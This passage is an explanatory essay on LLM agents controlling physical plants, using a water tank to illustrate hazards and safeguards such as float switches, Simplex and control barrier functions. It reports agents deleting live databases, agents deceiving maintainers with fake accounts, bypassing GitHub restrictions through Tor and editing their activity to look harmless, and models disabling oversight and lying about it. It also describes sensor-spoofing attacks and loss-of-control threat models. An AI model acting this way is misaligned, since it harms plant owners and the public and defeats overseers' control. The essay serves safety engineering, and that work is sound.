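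Yang and colleagues cite a similar case on a real street in San Francisco, where a self-driving taxi misclassified the situation around it and pulled over when it should have stayed where it was, dragging a pedestrian along the road.

Data can also be accurate but too old. Suppose the tank's digital twin updates its estimate every second, but uses gauge readings that arrive three minutes late because of a network delay. If the pump stopped three minutes ago, the twin still shows 80 while the tank holds 86. The estimate looks current because the twin has just computed it. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend judging the age of data by when the sensor took the measurement.

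An attacker can deliberately give an agent a false picture of its surroundings. *RIPA* (2026) studied robots controlled by a language model and fed one of them false but plausible distance readings. Ordinary software turned the readings into a description of the robot's surroundings, which became part of the model's instructions. The model then produced the unsafe movement itself. Because the attacker sent no movement commands, a defence that looks for suspicious commands from outside would find nothing.

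According to *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), such an attack could use any channel that supplies data to the model. An LLM agent tends to have more of these channels than a PLC because it may also read logs, manuals and maintenance notes.

False data can deceive the people in the control room too. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) models an attacker who sits between a plant and its controller and can change both the commands and the measurements. The plant then appears to be running normally and no alarm sounds. At the tank, the pump rule, the agent and the operator would all rely on a forged reading of 80, so having the operator supervise the agent would add no protection. A flow meter would reveal the discrepancy only if the attacker could not forge its readings as well. The float switch at 90 would still work, because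 it has its own relay and doesn't use the network.

### One mistake in development, testing and operation

Engineers rely on testing to catch mistakes in code, and on monitoring to catch what testing misses. This works much less well if the agents that do the testing and monitoring share a mistaken belief.

Suppose the tank's old gauge read zero when it failed, but the new one keeps showing its last reading. The manual still describes how the old gauge fails. The coding agent reads the manual and writes a rule that closes the inlet if the reading is zero. The testing agent reads the same manual, forces the reading to zero and sees the inlet close. Months later, the gauge fails at 80 and the pump stops. The operating agent, which has also read the manual, sees a steady 80 and concludes that the tank is operating normally, but the volume reaches 90 in five minutes.

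Yang and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which a defect from development can lie dormant until particular conditions arise and then start a failure in operation. They also warn that duplicate sensors can share a power supply or a calibration error, so two sensors don't guarantee two independent readings.

Language models bring further reasons to expect shared mistakes. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) argues that when a model writes code and then tests for it, errors in the code become part of the text that shapes the tests. The tests may then confirm the faulty behaviour. Using a second model helps less than one might hope, because different models can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer substantially more often if both were accurate overall or came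 from the same developer. As models improve, they may make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

Misreadings shared between agents can greatly reduce safety. Suppose the coding agent misreads one requirement in ten, and the testing and operating agents each independently miss one in ten of these errors. An error would then go undetected in one requirement out of 1,000. If the testing and operating agents each shared the coding agent's misreading half the time instead, the figure would be 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in 40.

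It is hard to find out how independent a set of agents is. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compares programs that different models wrote for the same task, and concludes that manual inspection is still the most reliable way to tell whether two failures have the same cause. Even perfectly independent models would have failed in the gauge example, because all three agents relied on the same manual. Unplugging the gauge during commissioning would have exposed the mistake, because that test doesn't rely on a description of how the gauge behaves.

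If an agent also writes the hazard analysis, the analysis can contain the same mistake. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to an AI tool that carries out STPA. The hazards it found include a report issued with unresolved validation errors and a tampered system description that steers the whole analysis.

### Sensible actions that conflict

Two agents can cause an accident even if neither is wrong about anything within its own job. Suppose one agent manages the tank's electricity costs by switching the pump off when power is expensive and letting the volume climb from 80 to 87 before pumping again. A second agent defends the plant against cyberattacks by resetting the PLC, which, as before, lets in 4 cubic metres of water.

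If the volume starts at 80, either agent alone would keep it below 90. But if a reset comes just as the cost agent is about to restart the pump, the volume reaches 91. Each agent could pass every test on a simulator that didn't include the other agent.

Bertino and Nadjm-Tehrani describe the same weakness in smart homes, where each app controls one device according to a narrow goal, without a view of the whole house. For example, an app may switch on a heater below a certain temperature. They present a controller called Jarvis that oversees all the devices and permits only changes that were common enough during a learning period supervised by the user. Jarvis would block a PLC reset at 87 if nobody had performed one during that period. But it would also block the command to close the inlet after a pump failure if the pump had not failed during that period.

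An STPA of the tank would have to include every controller that can affect the water and check their commands in combination. The work grows quickly, since ten agents form 45 pairs. One way to reduce it is to give each piece of equipment a single controller and have the other agents send their requests to that controller. The rule would also have to cover resets, because the security agent never gives the pump an order. Past accidents offer little guidance here, since only one of the 42 robot accidents in *AUDITA* involved a chain of delegated tasks.

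### Damage by agents in 2025 and 2026

Agents with operating rights have already damaged live computer systems. In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted the production database of the company SaaStr during a code freeze, although the user had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. Anthropic's Claude Code removed the live infrastructure of DataTalks.Club. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) examines both cases.

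News outlets have reported several cases of agents destroying data. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) says that an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted the database in nine seconds. No supervisor could have stepped in that quickly. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports that Claude Code allegedly deleted a developer's files at more than 450 a second. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database after mistaking it for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data.

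Incident reports need checking. Wang and colleagues collected 253 incident records and had to correct 76 of them. According to one headline, an AI agent deleted a season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

They then tested whether the reported causes were the real ones. For each incident they built an offline copy of the situation with the suspected hazard, *H*, and a second copy without it. They ran the same models on both and compared how often the harm, *h*, occurred:

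effect of the hazard = Pr(*h* with *H*) − Pr(*h* without *H*)

In the Replit case, the suspected hazard was software tests that used the live database. Current models wiped the data in about half of the runs with this hazard, but in none of the 15 runs where the tests used a temporary database. Across 108 such replications, five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18 to 33 per cent of runs, compared with at most 1 per cent without the hazard. These figures apply to situations that had already gone wrong once, so they are not failure rates for ordinary use.

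Of the 72 incidents that caused real harm, 62 involved no attacker. The agent typically did what its task required and missed an ordinary hazard. In STPA terms, the agent's process model was wrong. A warning can help, but only if someone already knows about the hazard. Warnings that named the hazard and its consequence reduced the harm for all five models, in one case to 2 per cent of runs. With a note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard, the harm rate was still 83 per cent or more.

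*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 public records of agent-related events since 2022. In 92 of these, a system failed without any adversary, and 87 of those failures caused real harm. The registry depends on what people disclose and doesn't count the agents that worked properly, so it can't show how often agents fail.

None of the database and file deletions described here had a reported physical effect. Physical accidents have involved other kinds of machine. In July 2025, for example, a Unitree H1 humanoid robot lost control and damaged equipment during testing, and reports attributed the incident to a malfunction. There appears to be no well-documented case in which an LLM agent with operating rights over a plant physically damaged it. This is only weak evidence that such agents are safe, because few of them have had that authority.

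The mistake behind the Replit incident could easily occur at a plant. If an agent testing PLC code mistook the tank's live PLC for its test copy and forced the gauge reading to 70, the pump rule would stop the pump. With the inlet fully open, the tank would fill from 80 to overflowing in ten minutes unless the float switch closed the shut-off valve.

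## Whether an agent might act against its instructions

The accidents considered so far came from mistakes and badly specified goals. An agent could also do something its instructions forbid, such as rewriting the tank's control code after an engineer has told it not to. Safety researchers call the most serious outcome of such behavior "loss of control".

### From loss of control to a flooded tank

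The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A general-purpose system can do a wide variety of tasks, so the definition covers LLM agents but not the program that sets two valves at ENEOS. Bengio and colleagues distinguish loss of control from today's cases of AI behaving in ways nobody intended, which people can usually correct.

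Physical harm can occur without loss of control in this sense. Suppose an agent stops the tank's pump and holds the inlet open against the operator's orders. The operator can easily regain control by closing a hand valve, but the water may have passed the safe limit by then.

According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control would need systems with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives them the opportunity. The environment matters in three ways: how critical the connected systems are (energy grids are one of their examples), what channels the AI can act through, and what it has permission to do. For a physical plant, the argument can be put like this:

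1. An agent is able to operate industrial equipment and to reach equipment that nobody gave it.
2. It sometimes pursues a task by forbidden means.
3. It has a path to actuators or control code.
4. People and safeguards fail to stop it in time.
5. Therefore, an agent could cause physical harm against its instructions, and in the worst case people could lose control of the plant.

The conclusion requires all four premises to be true of the same agent at the same plant. How likely that is can depend heavily on whether the agent's ability makes the other premises true. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose an agent does 100 tasks a day at the tank. In one task in 1,000 it tries something forbidden that would flood the tank, it finds a path to the equipment in one attempt in ten, and the float switch and its valve fail one time in 100. If these events are independent, the tank floods on average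 once in a million tasks, or about once in 27 years. But an agent that is good at operating equipment may also be good at finding paths and disabling safeguards. If it always succeeded at both, the tank would flood about every ten days.

### Ability to operate industrial equipment

The clearest evidence of ability comes from the consultancy Booz Allen, which tested leading models in an isolated laboratory built to resemble a manufacturing plant, with hundreds of devices, including real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the models met all eight objectives. In the last test, they took control of the arm and moved it. The models started without engineering documents and recovered from failed attempts.

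*AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) also reports that one run took just over 16 minutes to get from the edge of the network to the part that controls production. That is about half the 30-minute monitoring delay that Carlucci and colleagues found in AI companies' published safeguards.

These agents were told to attack, so the tests are evidence of what models can do but not of what they would do unasked. The models paused for human approval before any physical action, as the test's rules required. This is only slight evidence that the models follow instructions, because the software around a model could just as easily have caused the pause.

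A laboratory is also easier to attack than a working plant in some respects. Firewalls and other security tools slowed the models or flagged unusual activity, and an alert operator might have acted on those flags. One controller also rejected a stop command at first, and in one run a local setting prevented a remote motor start. Booz Allen has a commercial interest because it sells defences against AI attackers, but that is a weak reason to dismiss the movement of the arm.

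There is less evidence from outside laboratories. Pogorelec describes an intrusion that the industrial security company Dragos reported in May 2026, in which an attacker used commercial AI models, mostly Claude, against several Mexican government organisations. The AI identified a water-sector management system as a possible route to industrial equipment, but Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached that equipment.

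An agent needs far less ability to cause one accident than to evade people for months. The tank overflows ten minutes after the pump stops, so an agent wouldn't have to evade its operators for long. This weakens the common objection that agents aren't capable enough to escape human control. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents reliably failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles. That description already fits poorly with the models in Booz Allen's laboratory, which changed their approach when something blocked them. Bengio and colleagues also noted that the length of task agents could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

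If the risk is low mainly because models have limited ability, it will grow as they become more capable, unless safeguards or training also improve.

### Forbidden means

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, ran a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet.

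Anthropic's Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs (about 21 per cent), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did it in one of 35. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though some of the actions had limited effects outside the exercise.

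It is debatable whether these agents broke their instructions. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone or forbidden it, and AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the intended limits. A critic could reasonably say the exercise invited this conduct.

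However, AISI saw similar conduct in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended. Most people would also understand that permission to use the internet for a puzzle doesn't include permission to deceive strangers. An agent that needs every such limit written down would be a risk at a plant, because no engineer can list everything it shouldn't do.

Another objection is that the agents may have thought the people were part of the simulation. In August, AISI could not say when the agent understood that its actions were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this using simulated versions of the exercise in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it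 said an attack would harm real people, so a mistaken belief can't explain all of the behaviour. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

This matters for plants because engineers test agents on simulators and digital twins. An agent may have the same tools there as in the real plant, and a gauge reading of 80 doesn't show whether the water is real. If an agent takes more risks when it believes it is in a simulation, and it forms that belief for bad reasons, it could take those risks with a real pump.

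Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents on real systems, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during evaluations. The instructions had wrongly told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, so these cases are closer to honest mistakes. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. Four in 481 million is not a useful failure rate, because only 9.2 million of the transcripts passed the first check for signs of internet access, and in many of those the model probably had no reason to break into anything.

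Part of the July incident comes closer to disobedience. According to AISI, the agent that targeted the open-source project ran into some network restrictions on GitHub, which hosts the project, and used the anonymity network Tor to get around them. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions violated its terms of service.

Similar conduct could cause an accident at the tank. Suppose an agent has to reduce electricity costs and calculates that a target of 87 cubic metres would be cheapest, but the PLC rejects any target above 85. The agent should report that it can't set the target. If it has access to the control code and treats the rejection as one more obstacle, it might raise the limit to 90. It could do this without wanting to cause harm or having any goal beyond the one its owner gave it.

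The reports mention no physical damage from any of these incidents, which occurred in settings that differ from a plant in many ways. AISI warns that it observed only a few events, under very specific conditions, and can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It would be a mistake to apply Mythos 5's 21 per cent to a tank, because that rate comes from one hard exercise.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. The cause could be better training, or the newer models may realise more often that they are being evaluated. The second explanation would be a problem for engineers, because an agent that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass every trial during commissioning and still misbehave in operation. AISI points out that finding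 out whether a model will misbehave when it has the chance is a much harder scientific problem than finding out what it can do.

### A path to the equipment

An agent that disobeys its instructions can't move water unless it has some way to affect the pump, the inlet or the people who operate them. For decades, owners protected industrial equipment mainly by keeping its network isolated. *Critical Infrastructure Under Attack* (Capra, Forbes and colleagues, 2026) describes how that isolation has eroded. The article appeared in Booz Allen's own magazine, but companies that build industrial software describe a similar trend with more enthusiasm. *Agentic AI in OT* (Krans and Idzikowski, 2026) describes software moving from displaying data to starting corrective actions by itself, which relies on connecting office systems to industrial ones.

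Human attackers have already found paths into some plants. Over about six months in 2026, they disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, according to Pogorelec. They also took a gas-turbine plant in Britain offline for four days.

An agent that works for the plant may not need to break in, because the owner may have unknowingly given it access to the equipment. Suppose an agent's only listed tool reads the tank's gauge, but the agent runs on an engineer's computer that can also load code onto the PLC. If the agent can run other programs on that computer, it can reach the pump through the PLC. Bengio and colleagues expect economic and competitive pressure to encourage companies to deploy AI in sensitive places and spend less on limiting its permissions.

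An agent can also act through people or other agents. In AISI's exercise, the agent couldn't approve its own code, so it tried to persuade someone who could. An agent that can only write maintenance reports might similarly convince an engineer to raise the tank's alarm threshold. One agent in the exercise left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. If an agent without access to the pump can leave instructions for one that has it, checking each agent's permissions separately isn't enough.

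The best objection is that few owners have given agents such paths. None of the published systems described earlier combined high intelligence with the authority to change a running plant. If a plant keeps to this arrangement and has checked for accidental paths, the argument fails no matter how the agent is disposed to behave. But the objection rests on current practice, which software vendors are working to change.

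### People and physical safeguards

In the July incident, the maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI concluded that in several cases the worst was only narrowly avoided, through human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

The response was also slow by the standards of a plant. The unauthorised actions took place between 25 and 28 July, and AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm on the 28th. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour, which is quick for an office network. If an agent stopped the tank's pump with the water volume at 80 and the inlet fully open, an hour's delay would let 100 cubic metres of water spill.

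Monitoring may also not work against an agent that tries to avoid it. Bengio and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and afterwards made false statements about it. This evidence is weaker because the researchers practically asked for such conduct. But the agent in AISI's exercise had no such instruction, and when someone publicly challenged its code, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

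In its October account, AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that US agencies led by the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency published voluntary guidance on the same problem that month. The account and the guidance both concern AI developers and evaluators, but plants, unlike software companies, can use safeguards that contain no software.

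The tank's float switch is one of these. It has its own relay, no network connection and no code to edit. Even if an agent stopped the pump, falsified the gauge reading and lied to the operator, the valve would still close. The agent could defeat the switch only by getting someone to tamper with it by hand. For overflow, the switch is a stronger reply to the argument than any test of the agent's character.

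The reply is weaker at plants where the safety equipment can communicate with the control system, as it can in some newer designs. If the owner replaced the relay with a safety PLC on the same network as the pump's PLC, an agent might be able to change the safety PLC's threshold from 90 to 99. The failure rate implied by the valve's safety integrity level would then understate the risk, because it doesn't account for tampering.

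Owners install safety functions for hazards identified in advance, but an agent looking for ways around obstacles may create a hazard that nobody anticipated. For example, even a perfect float switch protects only against overflow, and it would not trip if an agent kept the inlet closed and left a sprinkler system dry.

### What the experts disagree about

Experts differ greatly on how likely loss of control is. Bengio and colleagues report that some consider it plausible that outcomes could be as extreme as human extinction. Others think AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour before it causes a catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them.

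The tone of some assessments changed during 2026. In February, Bengio and colleagues described the relevant capabilities as rudimentary and mostly confined to laboratories. In July, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) called behaviour that undermines control a major practical problem for safety testing and an early warning of loss of control. The two documents share several contributors, including Bengio, so they aren't independent assessments.

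The July incident doesn't settle the matter, because both sides can explain it. A sceptic can point out that AISI removed the usual protections, that the attempts failed and that nobody was harmed. Someone more worried can answer that AISI had never before seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting, and that the attempts failed because particular people were careful. Better evidence would come from agents that have explicit limits, a real way to reach equipment and no indication that they are being tested. There appear to be no published figures on such agents in physical plants, and collecting them safely would be difficult.

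A plant's owner has to make decisions before the experts agree, but some of those decisions don't depend on who is right. If the tank's float switch is kept off the network, someone has to walk over occasionally to inspect it, but that is so little work that even an owner who doubts an agent would act against its instructions has little reason to connect it.

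## Technical limits on what an agent can do

A tank's float switch is easy to trust because it is simple. An engineer can lift the float by hand and see whether the valve closes, but no practical number of tests would show everything an LLM agent might do. Control engineers therefore let a component that nobody can verify run the plant, alongside a much simpler, verified component that can override it.

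*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) uses sorting to illustrate the idea of "using simplicity to control complexity". A fast, unverified program can rearrange a list but can't add, delete or change items. A short verified routine then checks whether the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, a slow verified program sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, even if a person does the fast sorting instead of a program.

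Commands to a plant are harder to check than lists. Nobody can say whether a pump rate of 1.7 is correct, but engineers can often work out whether the plant could recover from the state the command would put it in. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might make the plant unstable and accept every other command without requiring proof that it is correct.

### Switching to a simpler controller

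The Simplex architecture is based on an idea Sha published in 2001. Crenshaw (2008), in a thesis supervised by Sha, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) lists the parts: a primary controller that is not fully verified, a backup controller, a monitor that watches for approaching danger, and decision logic that selects which command reaches the plant.

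Suppose an agent sets a tank's pump rate and a backup can close the inlet. Closing the inlet takes a minute, during which one more cubic metre flows in. If the pump has stopped, the backup can keep the tank within its limit of 90 cubic metres only if it starts closing the inlet at 89 or less. At 89.5, the tank is still within its limit, but it may be too late to keep it there. Hobbs and colleagues compare such states to a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour.

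Every half minute, the system goes through these steps:

1. The agent proposes a pump rate.
2. The decision logic predicts the volume half a minute later at that rate.
3. If the prediction is 89 or less, the command goes to the pump.
4. Otherwise, the backup closes the inlet.

With the volume at 88.4 and the inlet fully open, a pump rate of 1.5 would bring the volume to 88.65, so the command goes through. A rate of zero would bring it to 89.4, so the inlet closes instead. Each accepted command leaves the tank in a state the backup can handle, so the backup remains available at every later step.

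The prediction assumes that the pump delivers what the agent asks for. If the pump stops just after the decision logic accepts the rate of 1.5, the volume reaches 89.4 by the next check and 90.4 by the time the inlet has closed. To cover pump failures, the prediction has to assume that the pump delivers nothing. The backup then takes over at any volume above 88, whatever the agent proposes.

The system also needs a rule for handing control back. If it handed control back as soon as the volume fell below 88, the inlet valve might open and close every few minutes. Hobbs and colleagues call such rapid switching "chatter" and warn that it can wear out actuators. A common solution is to keep the backup in charge until the plant meets a separate condition, such as a volume below 82. This sacrifices some performance because the backup controller is usually the less capable of the two, as *Towards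 Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) notes for mobile robots.

The method has saved at least one life, in a case where the unverified controller was a human pilot. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 fighter passed out during a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

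The collision-avoidance system's designers ranked their requirements as "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions", in that order. The order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and one told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make them do so. Plant operators may also switch off a filter that often interrupts the plant for no good reason, so the performance lost to a filter is also a safety problem.

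Engineers don't always have to verify the backup in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that relies on checks during operation instead. Hobbs and colleagues explain that such a system keeps the last backup plan that passed the check and follows it if no new plan passes. Mehmood and colleagues used this method to prevent collisions in simulated groups of F-16s flown by neural networks that occasionally gave unsafe commands. An LLM agent could in principle propose backup plans too, if an ordinary program could check each one in time.

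### Ruling out actions in advance

Simplex predicts what could happen from the plant's current state, whereas a shield is a small program that software generates before the plant starts. The shield blocks every action that might leave the plant unable to recover. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) demonstrates the method on a 100-litre hot-water tank. Nobody knows exactly how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, so a program has to learn to operate the inlet valve efficiently.

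In one example, a controller opens and closes the valve that fills a tank. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and the outflow is between 0 and 1 litre a second. Software combines these facts into a game with 602 states, in which the plant (the physical system being controlled) always makes the worst move the facts allow. The software then finds the states from which the controller can stay safe whatever the plant does.

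The resulting shield prevents the controller from opening the valve when the volume is above 93 litres, because the valve must stay open for three seconds once opened, which could add 6 litres. No engineer had to work out this limit, and an engineer might easily get such a limit wrong in a plant with many interacting rules.

A shield can give the controller a list of safe actions to choose from, or replace an unsafe action after the controller has chosen it. The replacement method also works with a controller that has finished learning. But a controller that learns with this kind of shield may keep proposing unsafe actions, because the shield always corrects them, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

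The proof covers only plants that behave as described. If the inlet could deliver 3 litres a second, opening it at 93 could bring the level to 102. The shield would still count as correct in the mathematical sense, because the guarantee does not apply to a plant that departs from its description.

### A limit that tightens near the edge

A control barrier function lets a filter intervene gradually instead of switching controllers. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the safe region by a function *h* that is positive inside it and zero at its edge. The controller has to keep:

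d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*)

Here α is a function that rises with *h* and is zero when *h* is zero. The plant may move towards the edge, but more and more slowly as it gets closer.

For the tank, let *V* be the volume, *h* = 90 − *V* and α(*h*) = 0.1 × *h*. Since *h* falls as fast as the volume rises, the condition becomes:

net inflow ≤ 0.1 × (90 − *V*), in cubic metres a minute

| Volume | Highest permitted net inflow | Lowest pump rate with the inlet fully open |
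|---|---|---|
| 70 | 2 | 0 |
| 80 | 1 | 1 |
| 88 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 90 | 0 | 2 |
| 92 | −0.2 | 2.2 |

If the agent starts at 80 and always uses the full allowance, the volume after *t* minutes is 90 − 10 × e^(−*t*/10). That is 86.3 after ten minutes and 88.6 after twenty, and it never reaches 90. Noise or an inaccurate model can push a real plant out of the safe region. Ames and colleagues point out that the same condition then drives it back, as the last row of the table shows.

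The filter changes the agent's command as little as possible. At 80 with the inlet fully open, a proposed pump rate of 1.5 passes unchanged, and a rate of 0.5 becomes 1. With many actuators, the filter has to solve an optimisation problem in every cycle to find the nearest safe command. This is difficult for very fast plants, so *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula that can replace the usual solver.

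The filter also rejects some safe plans, including the model-predictive controller's earlier plan to lower the tank to 65 and leave the pump off for ten minutes while the price is high. The filter would restart the pump once the volume passed 70, so the plant would pump about 4.4 cubic metres at the high price. Replacing 0.1 with 0.4 would allow the whole plan, but the tank could then fill at full speed until only 5 cubic metres of room remained.

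Researchers have begun to apply these filters to language models. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper, cites work in which the filters ran inside a language model's planning loop without reducing the number of completed tasks, provided the model of the plant was accurate enough.

### What the guarantee assumes

According to Du and Chan, a runtime filter limits the effect of a language model's errors, whatever their cause. This is a strong argument for using one with a highly intelligent agent, because the proof that the filter works doesn't get harder as the agent gets more complex. But the proof holds only if the sensors are accurate, the model of the plant is correct, the actuators are powerful enough, the engineers have specified the right safe region, and the agent can't alter the filter.

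**Honest sensors.** Suppose the tank's gauge reads 5 cubic metres too low. The filter subtracts the false reading from 90, so it actually enforces:

net inflow ≤ 0.1 × (95 − *V*)

At a true volume of 88, the filter permits a net inflow of 0.7 instead of 0.2. At 90 it still permits 0.5. If the agent starts at a true volume of 80 and uses the full allowance, the water passes the safe limit after 11 minutes and approaches 95, even though the filter is working as designed. The tank holds 100, so this fault alone would not make it overflow. But if the pump then failed at 95 with the inlet fully open, the tank would overflow in two and a half minutes.

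Whether the agent would use the full allowance depends on its goal. An agent that minimises pumping cost would keep the volume as high as the filter permits. The better it is at optimising, the more likely it is to operate at the filter's limit, where an error in the filter matters.

If the engineers know that the gauge can be wrong by up to 5, they can lower the filter's limit from 90 to 85, which gives up some of the tank's capacity. They can also give the filter its own gauge. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a filter that relies on the same corrupted data as the planner can fail along with it.

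The filter needs a correct model of the incoming flow to convert the limit on net inflow into a pump rate. If the model sets the incoming flow at 2 cubic metres a minute and the inlet delivers 2.5, the filter permits a net inflow that is 0.5 cubic metres a minute too high. As with the faulty gauge, the volume can then pass 90 after 11 minutes and approach 95.

**The filter needs enough actuator power to satisfy the barrier condition.** With a worn pump that delivers at most 1.5, it can't do so at volumes above 85 when the inlet is fully open. If the pump stops, it can't do so at any volume above 70 unless it can also close the inlet. *Safe-SDL* (2026), which proposes barrier functions for AI-run laboratories, explicitly assumes that the controls have enough influence over the quantities that matter for safety.

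**The right safe region.** The tank's limit is a single number, but many other safety rules exist only as sentences in manuals, and somebody has to turn them into conditions that a computer can check. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents software that does this for laboratory robots. For example, it turns a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with bleach into a check that blocks a robot from pouring one into a container that holds the other.

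They tested translators on rules from sources that had not appeared in training, then ran the resulting checks on simulated laboratory tasks:

| Result | Basic language model (%) | Best translator (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe events | 39.5 | 23.8 |
| Unnecessary interventions | 11.3 | 6.2 |
| Tasks completed | 69.7 | 81.2 |

Runtime checks were active in both cases, so the improvement came from better translation of the rules. The better translation made the robots safer and more productive, which suggests that filters reduce performance partly because their specifications are badly written. But nearly a quarter of outcomes were still unsafe, and the best translator reproduced the exact condition for only 23 per cent of the rules, although some of its other conditions may have been close enough to work.

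### When the agent also writes the code

Sha requires that faults in the unverified software can't corrupt the simple component. This is easy to ensure if an agent can only propose pump rates, but much harder if it can edit the control code, because the filter may be part of the same program.

The agent can weaken the filter by changing 90 to 95 in its code, or get the same result by editing the line outside the filter that converts the gauge's depth reading into a volume. It could also add a long calculation that makes the filter run late, violating Sha's requirement that the simple component meet its deadlines. Hugues and Cancila (2022) warn in *Increasingly-Autonomous CPS* that an AI function's varying use of memory and processing time can disturb the rest of a system.

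An agent could do any of this by accident. For example, it might find two slightly different conversion formulas in old code and merge them to tidy the code. Tests of the new pump rule could still all pass, because the rule and the tests would use the same wrong volume.

The problem also affects one of the main attractions of filters. Hobbs and colleagues say that engineers don't have to verify the filter again when they change the primary controller. This could save a lot of work if an agent rewrites the pump rule every week. But the saving depends on the agent leaving the filter's inputs, timing and assumptions about the plant unchanged, and somebody has to check that it has.

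The most convincing solution is separate hardware. *S3A* (2012) describes a version of Simplex that protects a plant from malware in its main controller. The backup controller and the decision logic run on a separate chip, and the logic monitors the behaviour of both the main computer and the plant. For the tank, the filter could run on a second small PLC with its own gauge. The agent would have no permission to change that PLC's program and no network connection through which to do so. A person would have to enter any new safe limit by hand, but the limit should rarely change.

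### Safety functions and permissions

The tank's float switch protects against several of the failures described above because it doesn't depend on the gauge or the filter. In the example of the faulty gauge, the net inflow at a true volume of 90 is only half a cubic metre a minute, so the valve has plenty of time to close. A separate safety function is also easier to analyse than one embedded in control code, and *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum) treats separation as a way to limit complexity.

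The switch can't replace the filter, because it doesn't take the agent's commands into account and trips only at the limit. If it tripped every day, it would interrupt the water supply and wear out the valve. With both in place, the filter handles most bad commands smoothly, and the switch covers cases where the filter's assumptions are wrong.

Permissions limit which commands an agent can send. In *Governance Models for Agentic Software Delivery*, Kagai (2026) argues that a program outside the agent should enforce them, because an agent that makes its own plans can accidentally bypass a rule written into the usual procedure. The program would approve each plan, reject it or refer it to a person. The paper proposes this design for releasing business software and reports no tests.

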